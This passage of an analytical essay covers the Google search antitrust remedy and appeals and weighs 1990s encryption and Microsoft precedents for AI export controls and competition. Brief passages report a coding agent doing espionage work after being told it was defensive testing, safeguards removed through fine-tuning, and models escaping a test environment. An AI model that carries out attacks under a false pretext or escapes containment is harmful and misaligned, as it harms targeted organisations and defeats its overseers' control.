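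The judge's own figures give this some support. Google had nearly 90 percent of American searches in 2020. Paid defaults and downloaded copies of Chrome accounted for 70 percent of all searches. Even if Google won every one of those, it must also have won around two-thirds of the remaining 30 percent, where it had no such advantage. Many people evidently preferred Google. But some of the quality they preferred came from data Google had collected through the defaults, so their preference does not show that Google would have done as well without the contracts.

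### The remedy of September 2025

The government asked for much more than it got.

| Government's request | Judge's decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome | Refused |
| Ban on payments for search defaults | Refused, but Google may not pay for exclusivity, and partners may change the default every year |
| Compulsory choice screens | Refused |
| Access to Google's data | Google must share some user data and a single snapshot of part of its search index |
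| Access to Google's results | Rivals may license results and text advertisements for five years |
| A technical committee | Granted, on the Microsoft model |

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome under the standard that Kollar-Kotelly had applied to Microsoft, which requires stronger proof that the illegal acts preserved the monopoly when the remedy is harsher. He found the proof against Google stronger than the proof against Microsoft had been, but not strong enough to justify forcing Google to sell a business. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies.

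He found no good evidence that choice screens would improve competition in search, according to 9to5Mac. The modest results of Mozilla's browser experiment are consistent with that finding.

The payments were a harder question. Mehta thought that banning them could bring "a much-needed thaw", because Apple and the others would have to look elsewhere for revenue. He declined to do so because the lost income might hurt those companies and, through them, the buyers of phones and browsers. One study before him predicted that a ban would cut Google's share significantly and leave consumers worse off, since most currently prefer Google. The study did not estimate the long-run benefit of more competition, which a ban was meant to bring about. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if his other measures did not restore competition.

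Only a "qualified competitor" can use the data and the licensed results. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising. To encourage such companies to build their own engines, Mehta limited licensed results to 40 percent of a competitor's queries in the first year and a smaller share in each later year. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment that December, also requires competitors to requalify every year, because Mehta worried that a company might otherwise qualify, drop its plans and keep the data.

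The order took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years, but the data sharing has started slowly. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that in May Google still did not have to hand over any data, because the five-member technical committee had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who qualifies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since complained to the trial court that the enforcers want measures beyond what the judge intended. Microsoft's protocol documents took years longer than expected, and a similar delay here would use up much of the order's term.

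### What the chatbots changed

"The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, referring to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It influenced him in two different ways.

The judge found Google's continued payments for defaults "more palatable" than he had a year earlier, because the AI companies were in a better financial position to bid for defaults than Google's older rivals. He could only hope that Google would not outbid them anyway.

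Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) credits AI with sparing Google a breakup. According to the Justice Department, however, Judge Mehta declined to order the sale of Chrome because the evidence of causation was too weak. AI seems to have mattered more to his decision on payments.

AI also led him to broaden the order. He did not want Google to repeat its search tactics with Gemini, its AI assistant, so the ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini too. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* notes that some earlier contracts had tied products such as the Play store and Gemini to the use of other products. AI companies can also become qualified competitors and receive Google's data.

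The parties then argued over what counts as an AI product. The government proposed anything that uses generative AI, which would have included features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed a short list of specific kinds of product. Mehta settled on products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from public information. This definition covers the Gemini chatbot but probably not a program that only generates images.

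In *United States v. Google LLC* (2026), a brief supporting Google, the Washington Legal Foundation objects that nobody proved anything about AI markets at trial. Google adds that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not exist in the period the court examined and are growing quickly without help, according to iClarified (2026). The Microsoft decree is a good answer to the first objection, because the appeals court upheld the decree's rule on server protocols even though that rule had no counterpart in the trial either. Google also weakened its position by proposing that the contract limits cover AI. The objection is stronger against making Google give its data to AI companies, which Google never accepted.

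### The appeals in December 2026

Google appealed in January 2026 and wants the whole ruling overturned. The case is now before the D.C. Circuit, the court that decided *Microsoft*.

The federal government has appealed too, but only over the payments. The Justice Department says in a footnote to its brief that it is no longer seeking a sale of Chrome, although the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, writes in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) that it still is.

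The government relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont. On the government's reading, a judge must first work out which remedies would restore competition, and may consider hardship to others only when choosing among those remedies. Mehta never decided whether his order would restore competition without a payment ban. The government's best example is Apple, because Mehta found that the payments kept Apple out of search, yet his order lets them continue. If the government wins, the question goes back to Mehta, since the government is not asking the appeals court to impose a ban itself.

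The court had not scheduled a hearing when the department filed the final version of its brief on 21 October. Both sides had asked for one as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, while the American Economic Liberties Project expected it in early 2027. So Google is subject to the order while the finding that it broke the law is in dispute.

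### How a platform can favour an assistant

**Preinstallation.** A browser that comes with a computer can bring its maker's AI assistant with it. Opera, whose complaint led to Europe's first browser choice screen, has tried to stop Microsoft from gaining this advantage through Edge by seeking to have the European Union designate Edge as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* that Opera lost in September 2026. Edge had enough users to qualify. But the European Commission had decided that it was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers, even though it comes with Windows, and the EU's General Court agreed, according to Pixel Magazine's *Tribunal da UE dá razão à Microsoft e deixa o Edge fora* (2026).

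Opera also complained to Brazil's competition authority in July 2025 that Microsoft uses Windows and its deals with computer makers to push people towards Edge. Little has been reported about the complaint since. A year later, Microsoft faced another accusation of using "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make (MediaPost's *Microsoft Accused Of Browser Abuse* (2026)).

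The American Economic Liberties Project says Google has paid Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones. Under Judge Mehta's order, Google may pay for a default but not for exclusivity. The group wants the appeals court to ban payments for both search and AI defaults.

**Integration into the operating system.** In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, with Apple paying Google a reported $1 billion. The deal looks like an ordinary purchase, but it is harder to judge because Google also pays Apple roughly $20 billion a year and could favour Apple by charging a low price for Gemini. An earlier arrangement, the iPhone's built-in link to ChatGPT, led Elon Musk's companies xAI and X to sue Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that it shut out other chatbots. According to iClarified, by May 2026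 Apple was preparing to open its next system, iOS 27, to other companies' assistants. That would remove much of the problem in future but would not undo any harm already done.

**Control of a messaging platform.** Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, but kept its own Meta AI in the app. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change. The European Commission opened a case the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to order access for rivals while it investigated. This is the closest of these examples to what Microsoft did, because Meta was cutting off access that rivals already had.

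**Data and computing power.** In December 2025 the European Commission also opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI. One of its concerns is that Google may train its models on the videos while YouTube's terms forbid rival developers to do so. Computing power raises a similar concern. Anthropic has committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, according to the American Economic Liberties Project, so it depends on a competitor for computing power. Netscape similarly depended on Microsoft when it was waiting for an API. But a large order is not evidence that Google is withholding anything, and Google has good reason to keep such a large customer happy.

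### Browsers then and assistants now

| | Browsers in the 1990s | AI assistants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Navigator, with over 70 percent of the market in 1995 | ChatGPT, with about 1 billion monthly users |
| Incumbent with something to lose | Microsoft, in operating systems | Google, in search |
| Incumbent's answer | Internet Explorer, free with Windows | Gemini, with 950 million monthly users, on phones and in search |
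| Other strong competitors | None of similar size | Several, American and Chinese |
| Cost of one more user | Almost nothing | Computing power for every answer |
| Changing product | A slow download | A free app or a website |

The first three rows match closely. In both cases a newcomer threatened an adjacent, more valuable business, and the incumbent used that business to distribute a competing product. The user figures come from the American Economic Liberties Project, which wants tougher remedies and so has a reason to stress Google's gains.

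The number of competitors is a difference, but it matters more to some customers than to others. Software developers can choose among many good models, and the OpenRouter figures show how quickly they switch. Among the public, two assistants have about a billion users each. The American Economic Liberties Project says Anthropic has retreated from consumer products. That seems overstated, because Anthropic said in June that hundreds of millions of people used the model it had to withdraw.

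Running costs are also very different. Anthropic's annualised spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was about 400 times Microsoft's yearly spending on Internet Explorer, before adjusting for inflation. Netscape could give away another copy at almost no cost, but an AI company pays for every question a free user asks. This favours companies with profits from another business, as Google has from search. The cost of each question also gives Google less reason than Microsoft had to push its product on people who will never bring in any money.

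Easier switching should help newcomers most, but the search case gives reason not to rely on it. Switching search engines has always taken a few seconds, yet Mehta found that people rarely do it. Many do not know that their browser has a default. An assistant may be harder to leave than a search engine once it holds a person's past conversations and can read their email.

### Whether the market will correct itself

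Mulholland complains that the 2024 ruling ignored rapid innovation and "well-funded start-ups". On this view, judges are repairing a market that AI is already changing, and they may do damage in the process. The best evidence for this view is ChatGPT, which reached about a billion monthly users mostly through its own app and website, even though a competitor controlled the main defaults. Edge also supports it, because the Commission did not consider the browser an important gateway even though Microsoft puts it on every Windows computer.

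Those who want stronger remedies reply that defaults become entrenched before a court can act. Gemini's share of the consumer chatbot market rose from 7 percent in December 2024 to nearly 30 percent by August 2026, according to the American Economic Liberties Project, which attributes the rise to Google's payments and the advantages of its search monopoly. But Gemini also became a much better product in that time. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know how much of the growth came from phones on which Gemini was the default. The group also reports no sign that Google's share of search is shrinking, so AI has not yet corrected the market as Mehta hoped.

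ChatGPT's large early lead does not guarantee that it will stay ahead. Netscape still had most browser users at the start of 1997, but it agreed to sell itself to AOL before the end of 1998. State enforcers fear that Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

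The courts are too slow to fix such a problem afterwards. Google's first exclusive contract with Apple dates from 2005, and the order against such contracts took effect in 2026. The ban on exclusive contracts for Gemini is therefore the most useful part of Mehta's order for AI, because it applies before Google has a monopoly there. The ban also does little harm if Mulholland is right, since a company with the best assistant can win customers without forbidding its partners to offer another. A payment ban would be riskier. Apple and smaller companies such as Mozilla would lose billions of dollars a year, and they would lose it unnecessarily if the market is already correcting itself.

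## Arguments from these cases to AI, tested premise by premise

People who cite the encryption controls in debates about AI usually want fewer restrictions on models, while those who cite the Microsoft case usually want antitrust enforcers to act sooner. Both groups make forecasts about AI from events in the 1990s, and their arguments depend on premises that may hold for one part of AI but not another.

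### Who has used the encryption comparison

In 2018, researchers who had met at an Oxford workshop on malicious uses of AI listed several similarities between AI and cryptography. Both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms instead of physical objects, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. The researchers expected governments to copy the encryption controls by default, and advised them not to do so, or to do so very cautiously. They were still open to some restrictions, and asked whether companies could limit misuse by hosting their models and whether scientists should assess the risks of some work before publishing it.

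*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. Vermeer calls encryption a "cautionary tale" and warns against policies that depend heavily on controlling software or model weights. But Vermeer thinks the spread of encryption was probably less dangerous than what people now fear from AI. For AI that could do great harm and needs scarce hardware, Vermeer looks to nuclear controls instead.

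The June 2026 order against Anthropic revived the comparison. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* cites Zimmermann and the Clipper chip, and concludes that "you cannot embargo math that's already out." A sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, starts from the same history but points out that a government can now cut off existing users. Graylin and Rosenwasser prefer a newer precedent, the chip controls, which they call "a cautionary tale, not a template".

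In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) place the encryption rules in a line of controls running from 1970s limits on powerful computers for the Soviet Union to today's chip rules. They argue that existing controls cover many of the components of an AI system, and that the new element is the training data. They would keep personal data out of commercial models, because armies could use models trained on it to pick targets. They doubt that withholding a model's weights protects anyone, since attackers with ordinary access can extract its training data or imitate it.

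### The argument from copying

The most common argument against controls on AI models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The encryption controls failed because software copies freely.
2. AI models are software.
3. So controls on AI models will fail.

Free copying explains only part of what happened to the encryption controls. Determined foreigners could get PGP, but most foreign users of American browsers had weak encryption until pressure from businesses and Congress changed the rules. Foreign Policy in Focus treats the transfer of the controls to the Commerce Department in 1996 as an admission that nobody could contain published mathematics. But the transfer kept the licence requirement, and the general limits lasted until 2000. If controls on AI software follow the same pattern, they should cause some years of delay before they collapse.

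The claim that AI models are software is true of the weights, but a government can also control hosted models and chips, so the argument has to be tested separately for all three.

For published weights, the conclusion is mostly right. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, though export controls can still work at other points. Officials could try to limit downloads to approved users. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that developers would then have to check every user's identity, which would destroy open access, and that foreign buyers could still use intermediaries.

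A government can still stop model weights from being published, and that decision matters more when anyone can copy them afterward, because it is the last chance to keep control. An American rule against publication would probably face the objection that Bernstein raised to licensing code, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech. The rule also would not cover Chinese developers, whose models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

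At best, then, a limit on publishing American weights would only delay the spread of AI abilities. Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that after one developer has demonstrated an ability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce, so a control has to hold back more people every year. If reproducing an ability costs $100 million at first and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $1.2 million after four years, which many companies and criminal groups could afford.

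The argument from copying is much weaker for hosted models. Foreign Policy in Focus describes a trained model as a file that people can send in seconds, but the weights of Fable 5 were never "already out", and the June order ended access to the model within hours. The article infers from the order's reversal that the order was hard to sustain while other companies sold similar abilities. That competition may have contributed, but the government also got new safeguards and commitments from Anthropic before it reversed the order.

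A foreign rival can still copy a hosted model's abilities by distillation. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. If Kratsios meant Fable 5, the public had been able to use it for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3. In that time, distillation might have improved the last stage of K3's training but could hardly have produced the whole model.

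Distillation also differs from copying a program because it takes many requests to a model, and the company running it can watch for them. Stout therefore wants companies to police access to their models and thinks they can do this better than any regulator. Nobody can monitor the users of published weights in this way.

Chips are physical, and even Foreign Policy in Focus treats them as an exception, but its claim that people cannot smuggle them in large numbers is too strong. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, which is enough for a serious research group but few compared with the number in the largest data centres.

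If chip controls fail, the more likely reason is that buyers learn to make substitutes. Stout describes research on the "China Rule", a set of American export controls from 2007. Imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. The lesson from encryption about copying doesn't help predict how long it would take to develop substitutes for advanced chips.

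### Whether wider access makes people safer

Opponents of the encryption controls also argued that strong encryption makes people safer. This was a good argument because encryption mainly protects its user. It can hide a crime, but it does not break into anybody's computer. An AI model that finds software flaws, however, can help a system's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them.

Foreign Policy in Focus says a model cannot tell from a request alone whether it is for attack or defence. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group told the company's coding agent that the work was defensive testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The article uses the case to argue that export restrictions cannot prevent such attacks. But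 if nobody can tell attackers from defenders, wider access also gives the tool to more attackers.

The case for open weights rests on the number of people who need protection. Stout points out that a subscription to a leading model can cost $200 a month, which makes it useless for protecting billions of devices. Small open models could run on those devices and check for fraudulent emails or signs of a break-in without sending private data to anyone. Open weights also help countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. Gomes argues that restrictions would push users in other countries towards foreign providers or unmonitored software.

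Hosted models can be tampered with too. Researchers cited by Gomes removed safeguards from an OpenAI model through the company's own customisation service, using ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI could close or monitor that service, an option the developer of a published model does not have.

Supporters of restriction can point out that attacks have become cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. Each attempt cost about £65, so a criminal could attack a hundred companies for £6,500. Defenders can search for flaws just as cheaply, but they also have to repair them, test the repairs and install them on every machine. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that models already find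 flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

The attacks seen so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. The British agency also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect. Good basic security would therefore stop many of these attacks, whether or not the attacker's model was open.

Foreign Policy in Focus also reports that organisations using a Mythos model under Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software before the June order. This is good evidence against cutting off defenders' access, but it does not support publishing the weights, because Anthropic chose who could take part. Giving defenders access first lets them repair systems before attackers get the same tool.

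The balance also depends on the kind of danger. A software company can often release a patch within days, but nobody can distribute a vaccine for a new disease that quickly. Just Security's article on open-source export controls proposes judging each model by what it lets people do that they couldn't already do. Developers would publish most models, but only vetted researchers would get one that could help design biological weapons. This is more sensible than one rule for all model weights, though it works only if tests find dangerous abilities before release.

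### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has a reason to wait even if the model is probably safe. Suppose that a year's delay deprives users of 4 units of benefit, and that the model has a 10 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm. If a year of testing were sure to reveal the danger, waiting would avoid 10 units of harm on average and would be worthwhile. If the tests had only a one-in-three chance of finding the danger, waiting would avoid about 3.3 units of harm on average, which is less than the benefit lost.

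Waiting also loses much of its value if another company will soon publish an equally dangerous model. In July 2026, the best open model was well behind the best hosted ones at breaking into computers, so an American company's decision not to publish could still make a difference. A company whose model only matched one that anyone could download would have much less reason to wait.

Restrictions can have lasting effects too. Export-grade encryption was still endangering websites fifteen years after the rules that produced it were relaxed. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, warns that Chinese companies are repeating Huawei's telecommunications strategy by giving away model weights and selling related products, so that customers come to depend on the companies. Countries can switch suppliers, at a cost, so a mistaken restriction is easier to correct than the publication of a dangerous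 model. But a government should consider that cost before assuming that a temporary restriction is harmless.

### The argument from browsers

Antitrust supporters sometimes argue that early enforcement kept the web open, that AI markets are like the browser market, and that early enforcement will therefore keep AI open. The law professor Tim Wu made a broader version of this argument in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), crediting cases against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft with making room for new companies.

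The Microsoft case came too late to help Netscape. If it kept the web open, it did so by making Microsoft more careful with later rivals, which is plausible but unproven. So the precedent better supports watching a company after it has broken the law than acting before a market has formed.

Governments that act earlier also know less about the product. Nobody had browsers in mind when writing the 1994 settlement with Microsoft, and a rule written for chatbots in 2023 might not have covered the agents that now shop and send emails for people.

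The AI market only partly resembles the browser market, since AI has more strong competitors and each answer costs money to produce. The word "open" also changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. An open web meant that anyone could publish a page and that people could read it with any browser. Openness in AI might mean that people can choose freely among assistants, or that anyone can download the weights. An antitrust court can protect that choice by banning exclusive contracts, but competing companies could still all keep their weights private. The Chinese companies that publish their weights do so without any antitrust order.

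The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against IBM in 1969 and dropped it in 1982, by which time the computer industry had changed. Critics cite the case as proof that courts are too slow for technology. Defenders of the case reply that IBM began to sell software separately from its computers in 1969, while it faced the lawsuit, and that this helped independent software companies grow.

### Safety rules against competition

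People who accept both lessons from the 1990s face a conflict if they also want safety rules, because companies of every size would have to pay for testing and security. A $10 million review would be about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Stout argues that a ban on open weights would go further and give a few American companies a "legally protected moat".

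Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, takes the opposite position. As quoted by Stout, Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones. Stout answers that Linux, a free operating system, reproduced many functions of Windows and still became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business. Linux shows that free software and private investment can coexist, but it is a weak guide to who would pay for the next leading model, because Linux did not require training costing billions of dollars. OpenAI sells access to closed models and would gain from less competition.

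Rasser answers the fear that companies would capture a new review agency by arguing that the present system is already open to capture, because companies' unverified claims helped decide what happened in June. China offers some evidence that review need not destroy competition. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 generative models had completed its mandatory filing by the end of 2025. But that count excludes any developers who gave up. Chinese officials also review political content, which makes their system a poor model for a safety agency.

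Competition has its own risk, because more companies means more chances for one to publish a dangerous model. If each of five companies independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent. With twenty companies, it is about 64 percent. Exempting small firms from safety rules, as California partly does, protects competition but leaves out some of the companies that could publish such a model.

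A market with only a few companies would not guarantee safety either. In July 2026 OpenAI, one of the richest laboratories in the field, disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame weak isolation and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards.

The conflict is greatest for models whose weights are published. Antitrust orders that let people choose among hosted assistants do not require anyone to publish weights, and a company can still withdraw a hosted model that proves dangerous.

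### Choosing a precedent

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a routine for officials drawn to a historical comparison. Officials should first write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present problem. Then they should list how the present resembles and differs from each past case that comes to mind, before drawing any lesson from it. The purpose is to understand the present problem better, since the past case cannot supply the answer.

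One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. A new strain at an American army base reminded officials of the 1918 influenza, which had killed tens of millions of people. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* gives a similar warning about comparing AI with nuclear energy. It adds that countries adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

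Expectations for AI chip controls depend heavily on which precedent one starts from. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies limited sales to communist countries through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its lists covered advanced computers and machine tools. Soviet computing stayed years behind, although central planning was probably part of the reason. Companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, for example, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Someone who starts from COCOM will be more hopeful about chip controls than someone who starts from encryption, and will worry most about whether allies cooperate.

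The lesson from satellites is less hopeful. After inquiries into American companies that had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, Congress returned commercial satellites to the Munitions List in 1999. European manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts as "ITAR-free", after the American International Traffic in Arms Regulations. American makers lost market share, though a slump in telecommunications hurt them too. Most commercial satellites went back to the Commerce list in 2014. The rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but foreign competitors gained from them. Free copying cannot explain that gain, because satellites cannot be copied the way software can.

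| Precedent | Likeness to AI | Difference from AI | Lesson it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Anyone can copy published weights | Companies can cut off users of hosted models | Controls on software mostly buy time |
| COCOM | A few allied countries make the most advanced chip equipment | China trades far more with the West than the Soviet Union did | Controls need allies |
| Satellites | Foreign suppliers advertise freedom from American rules | Manufacturers build few satellites, each for a known buyer | Controls hurt exporters when allies sell substitutes |
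| Genetic engineering | Researchers themselves gave the early warnings | AI developers agree less about the danger | A voluntary pause needs agreement on the risk |

Vermeer uses the case of genetic engineering. In the 1970s, scientists paused some experiments with recombined DNA, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on how to resume safely. The scientists observed the pause, partly because they were a small community with similar views of the risk. Vermeer contrasts this with a 2023 call to pause AI development, which even many of its signatories ignored.

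Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new facts would change the decision, a question that a doctor named Russell Alexander had raised during the swine flu debate. The question works well for both sides of the AI dispute. Someone who thinks controls on models are futile could say whether they would change their mind if open models fell two years behind hosted ones. Someone who wants to stop the publication of weights could say whether they would give up once an open model matched the best hosted ones at breaking into a test network.
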